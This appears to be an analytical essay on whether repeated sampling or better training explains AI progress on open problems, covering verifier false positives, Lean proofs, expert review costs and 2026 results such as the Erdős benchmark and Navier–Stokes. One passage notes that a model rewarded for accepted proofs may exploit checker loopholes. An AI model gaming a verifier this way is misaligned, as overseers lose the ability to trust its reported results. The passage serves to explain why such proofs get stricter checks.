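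Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Even with unlimited attempts, a weak model's accuracy can rise only to the share of its accepted programs that are correct. If that share is 80% for a weak model and a stronger model is right 90% of the time with one attempt, the weak model cannot catch up at any budget. Stroebl and colleagues found that, for this reason, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

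They also asked how many attempts a user should make if computation is free but a wrong program does harm. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one that passes is worth −c. If an attempt has probability p of producing the first and f of producing the second, it adds about p − c × f on average, so it is worth making only if p is greater than c × f. With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in one comparison. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and on the tasks that remain, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

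These exact limits apply to simple tasks and the models of 2024. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and for some models false positives increased so slowly that many more attempts were worthwhile. But the arithmetic implies a ceiling for any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception.

### Choosing an answer without a verifier

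A user without a reliable verifier can take the most common answer or the one that a reward model rates highest. In Brown and colleagues' study, voting stopped improving after 100 attempts. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, neither method improves reliably with more attempts. Voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Choosing by reward model fails because each extra attempt may produce a wrong answer that the model overrates.

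Their own method combines voting with the reward model. It discards answers that appear too rarely, then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. On 500 MATH questions, with 500 attempts each, it chose the correct answer for 86.0% to 87.4% of the questions, depending on the threshold for discarding answers. Voting alone scored 86.4% and the reward model alone 83.6%. The method's main advantage is that its accuracy stays high as the number of attempts grows.

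Discarding rare answers is a serious drawback for an open problem. In most of the tests of larger budgets, an answer was discarded unless it appeared in at least 0.5% of attempts, or ten times in 2,000. A correct answer with a probability of 10^(−4) per attempt would usually not appear even once in 2,000 attempts.

A lower threshold would keep it, but then the reward model has to be extremely accurate. Let ε² be the average squared error of its scores, and let k be the number of answers the user can submit. Leaving out constant factors, the method falls short of certain success by at most about

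√(ε² / (p × k)).

Di and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much better when there is a single correct answer. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, ε² is about f, so the shortfall with one submitted answer is about √(f/p). With p = 10^(−4) and f = 10^(−2), this formula gives 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot fall short by more than 1. With f = 10^(−6), it gives 0.1. Even clever selection therefore needs f to be far below p.

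Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, did without a reward model. A language model's uncertainty about the next token is low when it gives one token nearly all the probability. Their method picks the attempt with the lowest uncertainty near its end. They tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks, including these four:

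| Benchmark | One attempt | Most common answer | Least uncertain attempt | Any of 32 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 79.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | 35.0% |
| All seven, weighted by size | 37.0% | 40.9% | 41.9% | 66.4% |

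The method gained 4.9 of the 29.4 points that a perfect verifier would have added to the weighted average. Lucky guesses probably inflate the last column for GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice. On difficult medical questions, the method did slightly worse than a single attempt. Giannone and colleagues explain that a confident answer may still omit what the experts' marking scheme requires. Low uncertainty can help a user choose between ordinary answers, but it is weak evidence that a new and unusual argument is correct.

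### What Lean settles and what it leaves open

Lean accepts false proofs so rarely that one correct proof among a billion attempts would be easy to recognise. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 shows how far people can rely on Lean. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note, too long for anyone to referee in the usual way. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later.

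Accepting the proof required the formal statement to be right, the code to compile, the code to prove that exact statement, and the proof to be valid. Computers can check the last three conditions. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent programs compared the statements, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Whether the formal statement is right depends on human judgement. Here, the statement was already part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.

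Most open problems are less famous, so fewer people will have checked their formal statements. A small error can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. For example, if the formal statement of a conjecture about positive integers accidentally includes zero, a model may disprove it with a trivial counterexample. More attempts do not help, because they all address the same wrong statement.

Such slips matter most when the real problems are very hard. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 formal conjectures, 2% contain a slip that makes them easy, and the model can solve 1% of the others. Lean will accept about 30 proofs, and 20 of them will settle the wrong question. This is the same as the false-positive calculation, except that the errors are in the statements rather than the proofs.

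Critics have already questioned whether the formal statement in OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, matched the informal one, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The proof, which had a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, concerned equations with an added force, an easier problem than the famous one without it.

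Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A proof designed to deceive the checker needs extra precautions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. A model trained with rewards for accepted proofs may exploit any loophole that earns the reward, so its proofs should get the stricter checks even if nobody intended to cheat. This is one reason to rerun a proof from scratch and inspect its axioms, as the Erdős benchmark does.

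Writing a proof in Lean can also reveal why it fails. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes submitting a long paper that claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer doubted the proof but did not look for the error, and suggested formalising it. Fukui, a psychiatrist with no experience of Lean, did so with AI coding agents and found that the last step relied on a claim the paper had never proved. A verifier that identifies the missing step is more useful than one that only rejects the proof, because it shows where to focus the next attempt.

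### Proofs that experts read

When a proof is written only in ordinary mathematical language, experts have to read it to check it. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but had never made them public, and they kept them encrypted for a short time while others tried the questions.

OpenAI attempted all ten problems with an unreleased model. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five attempts as very likely correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI had at first believed that its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct too, but withdrew it within a week, after seeing the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Several other attempts were still under review. People with strong mathematical expertise had therefore accepted a wrong proof, even though they had only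 ten problems to consider.

The experiment is poor evidence of what the model could do alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and, for some problems, chose the best of a few attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* adds that the staff kept no clear records of the conversations.

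The model was still in training when the problems appeared, and the OpenAI researcher James Lee reports that it could already solve problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. This resembles a comparison of checkpoints from a single run, and it supports the view that training makes new problems solvable. But the later versions may also have benefited from more attempts and human suggestions, so the effect of training alone is unclear.

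The organisers ran the next round themselves, as described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They gave four AI systems ten new problems in a single session of up to 24 hours. About 30 experts graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor repairs. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven problems basically right.

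The referees repeatedly found that the proofs treated routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones. Some appealed to "standard arguments" without giving any, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Such errors take a lot of work to find because most of the proof is sound. For one failed solution to a probability problem, the referees had to construct a counterexample to show that a key lemma was false.

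Two of the systems made many calls to GPT-5.5 Pro, which also took part on its own with a single prompt per problem. This allows a rough comparison of sample budgets:

| System | Total cost | Cost on problem 3 (probability) | Result on problem 3 | Cost on problem 4 (geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | $117 | $16 | Rejected | $10 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | $4,799 | $637 | Rejected | $208 |
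| ProofCouncil | $3,186 (nine problems) | $712 | Minor revisions | $951 |

On problem 3, ProofCouncil used extra inference and produced a correct and partly new solution, but the UCLA system used almost as much and failed. No system made substantial progress on problem 4. With one run per system, these results are only anecdotal evidence of what more inference can achieve.

Experts do not have time to check all the answers from a very large sample budget. If all 30 referees worked throughout their two-day meeting, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time to check, while one answer from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12. At those rates, a thousand answers to one problem would cost $12,000, and checking them would take one mathematician about 1,500 working days, or six years.

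A user could ask an AI judge to discard most of the wrong proofs first, but current judges can be too lenient. *QEDBench* (2026) found that several inflated the scores of university-level proofs, in one case by up to 0.36 on a scale where the best model's proofs averaged 0.91. A judge's false-positive rate, f, is also hard to measure on research mathematics because few expert reports exist. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested automatic checking on 16 First Proof solutions, of which 13 were flawed. Even a judge that rejected all 13 could have a false-positive rate as high as 21%, by the same 95% bound that applies to failed attempts. To show that f is below 10^(−4), a judge would have to reject about 30,000 flawed proofs without accepting any.

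A model that can detect its own failures can save the referees some of this work. Solutions in the third batch, in October 2026, received scores from −1 to 1, and declining to answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that nine of ProofCouncil's solutions and seven of GPT-6 Astra's were judged correct. A third system, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

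### When the laboratory is the limit

In the natural sciences, checking a candidate answer often requires an experiment, and cheaper computation does little to reduce the cost of each experiment. Suppose a model designs proteins to bind to a target molecule, and each design has an independent one in ten chance of success. A laboratory that tested 29 designs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds.

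If only one design in 10,000 succeeded, the laboratory would need about 30,000 tests. Binding is also only an early step, since a protein that attaches to its target may still be useless as a medicine.

More samples can still help if a computer can screen the candidates before they reach the laboratory. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 candidates a year, and a screening program accepts every good candidate and 1% of bad ones.

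| Success chance per candidate | Candidates generated | Candidates that pass screening | Good candidates among the 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100, without screening | – | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 9,100 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 91,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

Generating 9,100 candidates raises the expected number of discoveries from 0.1 to 9. Generating ten times as many adds nothing, because the laboratory can test only a tenth of those that pass. Further progress requires a better screening program, more experiments or a model with a higher chance of success. Once the laboratory is at capacity, better training can help more than any number of extra samples.

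### Kinds of problem by cost of checking

Pass@k on a benchmark with known answers measures how often a user with a perfect verifier could get a correct answer from k attempts. The table ranks problems from easiest to hardest to check and includes a judgement on whether benchmark gains from repeated attempts should carry over to unsolved problems.

| Kind of problem | What checking requires | Should gains from repeated attempts carry over? |
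|---|---|---|
| Finding an object that a computer can test, such as a counterexample or a tighter packing | Usually seconds to hours of computing | Yes, because the same program can check solved and unsolved cases |
| Proving a theorem with an agreed Lean statement | Computing, after experts have checked the statement | Mostly, if the model can write the whole proof in Lean |
| Writing software | Automatic tests, then review and use | Partly, depending on how many faults the tests miss |
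| Proving a theorem in ordinary language | Days of expert reading per proof | For a few attempts, but not for thousands |
| Designing a protein or material | A laboratory test per candidate | Only up to the number the laboratory can test |
| Finding what an enzyme does, or whether a drug helps patients | Months or years of experiments | Very little |

A problem's position in this ranking can change. A conjecture moves up when somebody writes an accurate Lean statement of it, and a design problem moves up when a simulation becomes reliable enough to replace some experiments. Simulations also take time. Giannone and colleagues found that checking computer-generated engineering designs could take up to 40% of the time spent producing and checking them.

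A computer grades FrontierMath problems by their final answers alone. An open problem has no stored answer to check against, so if a model reaches the right number through a faulty argument, the user has little reason to believe it. High coverage on FrontierMath is therefore most relevant to problems where the user can test the answer directly.

How hard answers are to check also affects the choice between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version. The base model may solve more problems when given many attempts, but the trained version is right more often on a single attempt. A mathematician with a reliable Lean statement of a problem could use the base model's wider range of solutions, while a biologist who can test only ten designs would do better with the trained version.

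## What the record on open problems shows

In 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most announcements came from companies that had just trained a better model and could also spend heavily on each problem, so it is hard to tell whether the better model or the spending mattered more. One test, FrontierMath Erdős, gave several models the same open problems and the same budget.

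### Five models with $300 per problem

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from those still open. Each had to be important enough that a person who settled it could publish the result in a leading journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems this important. With one attempt at each conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3%. Four models settled none: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

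The difference between two and none could be luck. A model with a 3% chance of settling each conjecture would settle none of the 68 about 13% of the time. The extra attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom made with GPT-6 Astra are more informative:

| Number | What GPT-6 Astra proved | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A set of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
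| 74 | A graph that is close enough to two-colourable in every finite part needs at most three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of numbers have more distinct prime factors than the known bounds guaranteed | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate of a certain kind of graph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

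Conjectures 74 and 126 stand out because GPT-6 Astra settled them in the benchmark run, so a fair comparison excludes that run. In eight further attempts at the two conjectures, it succeeded every time. If they are about equally hard, its chance of success was above 69%, with 95% confidence. The other four models made eight attempts in total at the same two conjectures and failed every time, which puts their average chance of success below 31%. All of GPT-6 Astra's successes on these conjectures cost less than $300, so a larger budget can't explain the gap. The difference came from the new model, although the older ones might still succeed once in ten or twenty attempts.

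The budget also mattered on the other three conjectures. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, the attempts that used up their budget had actually spent $545 to $572. This mistake allows a small comparison between budgets. The model settled two conjectures within a true limit of $300 and a third, number 1, with nearly twice as much.

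Further attempts solved problems 548 and 571. The proof of 548 cost $363, less than the failed benchmark attempt on the same problem, so making another attempt mattered more than making a longer one.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the nominal cost of the benchmark run, but settled only two and a half times as many conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and every attempt failed. If all 56 had the same chance of being settled on each attempt, that chance would have to be below about 1.7%. But the chances surely differ, and with only about three attempts at each conjecture, a few could have a much higher chance.

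By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's web page. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 17 and had failed to settle the other 12. Only seven of its unsolved conjectures had fewer than two completed attempts on record, so it had failed at least twice on at least five of those 12. This suggests that a better model mattered, but the other solvers may have used larger budgets, and they did not have to write a complete Lean proof for $300.

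A score of zero also doesn't rule out success on other problems. Claude Fable 5 settled none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, but in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and credited the model with finding it.

### Tao's four shortcomings

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that researchers had mostly not gathered the rest of the evidence under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list four shortcomings that Tao identified.

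Companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. They often leave out how many attempts they made and what these cost. Skilled mathematicians may have steered the search through prompts that the companies never published. Part of a solution may also have already been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming, which is that companies seldom test different models on the same problems. Readers therefore can rarely tell from an announcement whether last year's model could have found the same proof.

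All five make it harder to separate the effects of training from those of sampling. Suppose a model fails 999 times and then finds a proof in an hour. If the company reports only the last attempt, an outsider will credit the model with far more ability than it has. Expert help can also lead outsiders to overestimate the model's ability, because it may reduce both the training and the computation a solution requires.

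### From ten results in August to Navier–Stokes

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published new AI-generated results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including several from Erdős. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of tokens. Without knowing how many problems the company tried, we can't tell whether its model solved most of them or very few.

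The next result took far more computation. The open question was whether a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found a flow that develops a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

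OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August and considered it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

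OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The company switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The agents had produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

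The model and the budget both changed during the run, so we can't tell from the proof which change was necessary. The new model solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, with 100 agents working for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. For Navier–Stokes, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would make 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many. Navier–Stokes seems to have needed a larger budget, but OpenAI did not try to find the smallest one that would work, and many of the 10,000 agents may have contributed nothing.

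The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, so about 170 billion went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reports no solution to any other Millennium problem from this effort. These failures are weak evidence about what the model could have done, since the company moved the agents off those problems within days.

There is also a dispute about how much the effort drew on other people's work. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that its model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, but accepted that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar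 to theirs.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, and it recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, although it considers this unlikely.

The dispute matters for more than credit because a short hint can help far more than extra time, as it did in the olympiad experiment by Hasan and colleagues. If a useful idea reached OpenAI's agents from outside, it could have helped more than thousands of extra agents. Even the rumour that a solution existed may have helped OpenAI decide where to spend its money. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster later announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

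### Three hours each in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also says that almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

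For this release, OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried. Leech and colleagues give these figures:

| | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a result of any kind | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Another 27% of the 372 results settle special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

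These results are the best evidence from the companies that training made the difference. Many of the problems were well known, and one agent solved them on a budget an individual could afford. A laboratory could have run an older model for the same three hours, or even thirty, at little cost.

But the low average leaves out the failures. If OpenAI spent Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 on every problem it tried, the whole project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. That range includes the $10,000 per solution that Adamczewski and Bloom calculated for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős conjectures.

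The success rate also depends on the choice of problems. The rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. The model is unlikely to have become so much worse by October, so the problems on the longer list were probably harder or were each given less computation.

At least one of the most important results had a larger budget. The Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie beyond a certain distance from that line, the first result of its kind. OpenAI says the proof did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

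Some of the proofs also depend heavily on recent work by people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite technique, and two recent papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. A model that had never read those papers would have had to invent the technique first, and repeated sampling seems very unlikely to have made up for not having read them.

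New results can make other problems easier as well. Four other papers in the October release cite the result on the zeros. Another famous problem is whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, and its solution depends on two more papers from the same release. In such cases a problem becomes solvable because the literature has grown, even if the model and the budget stay the same.

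### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In 3-SAT, a program must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple conditions. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

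Two companies' models solved the same long-standing problem within weeks of each other. If each model had only a one-in-a-million chance of success, that coincidence would be surprising. The coincidence is easier to explain if the newest models had a reasonable chance, although both companies may also have spent more on the problem than anyone had before.

The Riemann hypothesis is unusual because some of the failed attempts to resolve it are public. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to resolve it. Anthropic reports that the model failed but proved a related result. Scientific American wrote at the time, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". OpenAI's agents also tried the hypothesis in September, along with other Millennium problems. On 20 November, Alpöge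 released a proof that he had found with Claude.

Between August and November, Anthropic may have improved its model, and the amount of computation and human help probably changed too. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a counterexample to any general claim that AI needs such guidance to solve famous problems, but Marcus may well be right about the Riemann Hypothesis.

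Alpöge has not disclosed how much computation the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post by a blogger who does mathematics with AI, points to an unpublished draft of over 250,000 pages. The Lean version, with 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, followed within six weeks. The blogger spent $1,300 on subscriptions for a much smaller result and guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation.

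The length of the proof gives a firmer lower limit. At ten tokens per line, which is only an assumption, writing the final Lean code once would take 174 million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the final code would cost about $8,700, not counting failed ideas or revisions. No model could have written this proof for $300, however well trained. A large sample budget was therefore necessary, unless a much shorter proof exists.

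### Binder's count of the most-discussed problems

It is hard to tell from lists of announced successes how many important problems remain. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) starts with a ranking of open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. AI systems and people resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

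| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate per problem | Resolved since May 2026 | Yearly rate per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The recent rates are annualized from about half a year. People working without AI resolved only seven of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026, and AI systems, or people working with them, resolved the other 88, according to a passage from Binder in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

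Binder's list does not depend on what the companies chose to announce, so it avoids part of Tao's first objection. Unreported failures don't change the count of 95 solved problems out of 300, though any proofs that turn out to be wrong would lower it. The count still can't show how many attempts the solutions took.

Binder also examined whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, a task well suited to making many attempts and checking each one easily. Explicit counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Brute-force search for examples therefore can't explain most of the progress, although models may also find proofs by making many attempts.

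AI systems resolved five of the top ten problems and four of the next twenty. This difference is too small to show that the hardest problems were resolved fastest, even if the ranks are treated as tiers of difficulty. If the same nine successes had been distributed at random among the top 30 problems, the top ten would have received five or more about 10% of the time.

Fame is also a poor measure of difficulty. Mathematicians may mention a conjecture often because many other theorems depend on it, or because many people work in the field. An equally hard question in a small field gets few mentions. People solved problems at about 1% a year in every band of Binder's ranking, which would be odd if the famous problems were much harder and received the same effort. The famous problems probably received more effort, and AI companies have likewise sent their largest teams of agents to the Millennium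 problems. So the lack of a slope in the table is no evidence against the claim that training lets models solve harder tiers of problems.

### What the solutions cost

Binder also estimates how much computation the successful solutions used:

| | Problems with data | Mean computation | Range | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^18 to 8.0 × 10^19 | $110 |
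| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^18 to 2.0 × 10^21 | $940 |
| Finding the Navier–Stokes solution | 1 | 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP | – | $2.7 million |

The work on Navier–Stokes took about 24,000 times as much computation as the average solution, but only 6.5% as much as a training run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The average solution took about one part in 370,000 of the computation in such a run.

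Binder calls these estimates highly uncertain because the companies do not publish the figures he needs and report others inconsistently. The first row is based on nine solutions, and the computation per solution varied by a factor of 50. The companies may also have been more willing to publish figures for solutions that took little computation.

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI published the number of tokens but not the size of the model. Dividing Binder's compute total by 130 billion tokens gives 5 × 10^12 FLOP per token. If the model uses a third of that, the total is three times too high. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the same tokens would cost $6.5 million, more than twice Binder's dollar estimate, but the internal model may cost more or less to run.

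At the same rate, the average solution would come to about 5 million tokens, well within the 1 to 20 million that Leech and colleagues estimate for the October results. The two estimates may rely on the same statements from OpenAI, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

The cost of writing proofs in Lean may have lowered scores on the Erdős benchmark. On average, writing a solution in Lean cost more than eight times as much as finding it, and more than three times the benchmark's limit of $300. A few very long formal proofs raise this average, and many others would fit within the limit. Still, GPT-6 Astra may have found more than two solutions but reached the limit while writing some of them in Lean. The older models, which scored zero, may also have found solutions but reached the limit before finishing the Lean proofs.

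### What the companies could settle

Supporters of sampling can instead attribute the zeros to the older models' small budgets. Suppose that one of these models had a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training computation and needed 30 times as much inference to make up for it, the rate used earlier for most language tasks. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest solution to number 74 cost $47, so the older model would have needed about $1,400, but it had only $300. On these assumptions, the budget was too small to test whether more samples can replace training.

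The record is harder to reconcile with the strongest form of this view, that older models could have produced most of the results of 2026 if someone had paid for enough attempts. According to Epoch AI, efforts to solve Erdős problems with AI had already grown dramatically by the end of 2025. Nobody has counted the failed attempts, but they may add up to a very large sample budget. The October solutions then took one agent a few hours each. If older models had been only 30 times less efficient, more of these problems should have been solved earlier, at least among those that many people had tried.

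That pattern fits the view that training decides which problems a model can solve. The claim that more attempts merely improve reliability has less support, because GPT-6 Astra found new solutions to two open problems, numbers 548 and 571, only after further attempts. The attempts also did not all use the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of number 74, and three among the four proofs of number 126.

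The third view, that training makes extra inference more useful, explains the Navier–Stokes case most naturally. A model that could solve ordinary open problems for about $100 also made productive use of a budget thousands of times larger. Supporting this view also requires evidence that an older model made little progress with a similar budget. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may have a record of such a failure, and publishing it would do more to settle the question than another success.

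Other unpublished failures could weaken the case for training. OpenAI's successful run used one agent and one prompt, but several failed runs may have come before it. If the company made one attempt at each of its 4,000 problems, the average chance of success per attempt was about 9%. If it made ten attempts at each and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 9%. With a hundred attempts, it could be as low as 0.09%. In that case, much of the apparent effect of better training would come from the number of attempts.

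OpenAI could test this fairly cheaply. It could pick 100 random problems from those its model solved in October and give an older model 30 times the original budget for each, which would cost perhaps $300,000 to $3 million. It could also pick 100 random problems from the roughly 3,600 without a result and let the newer model try again with ten times the budget. If the older model solved most of the first hundred, more attempts could have replaced much of the training. If it solved almost none while the newer model made steady progress on the second hundred, that would greatly strengthen the case for the third view. Adamczewski and Bloom have called for a systematic study of this kind on the Erdős conjectures, with more attempts and larger budgets for each.

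## Forecasting when AI will solve a given open problem

Nobody has run the experiments that would decide between the three views, so forecasters have to work without knowing which is right. It helps to split the forecast into four questions: whether anyone will attempt the problem, whether a model can solve it at all, whether the budget will be large enough, and whether someone can check the answer. The three views disagree only about the second and third.

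### Four conditions for a solution

The chance that AI solves a problem by a given date is

P(attempt) × P(reach | attempt) × P(budget | attempt, reach) × P(check | attempt, reach, budget),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the four chances are 90%, 40%, 70% and 80%, the result is about 20%.

Each probability has to take the earlier conditions into account. Suppose companies attempt half of all open problems, and half of all open problems are within a model's reach. If the companies attempt only problems within reach, then 50% of open problems are both attempted and within reach, not the 25% given by multiplying the two halves.

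Someone will almost certainly try AI on a famous open problem in mathematics. Obscure problems may have to wait, though OpenAI tried about 4,000 in a single project. Binder points out that companies train their models mainly for coding and other valuable work, and that skill at mathematics is largely a side effect. Better models will therefore arrive whether or not anyone pays for mathematics, and the only cost of trying one on an open problem is inference.

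Whether a problem is within a model's reach is the hardest condition to estimate, and failed attempts are the main evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a problem is within reach, and that a large effort would have a 50% chance of solving it if so. If the effort fails, the forecaster should lower the 40% to 25%. But the lower figure applies only to the model that failed. Anthropic's research model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, and Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November.

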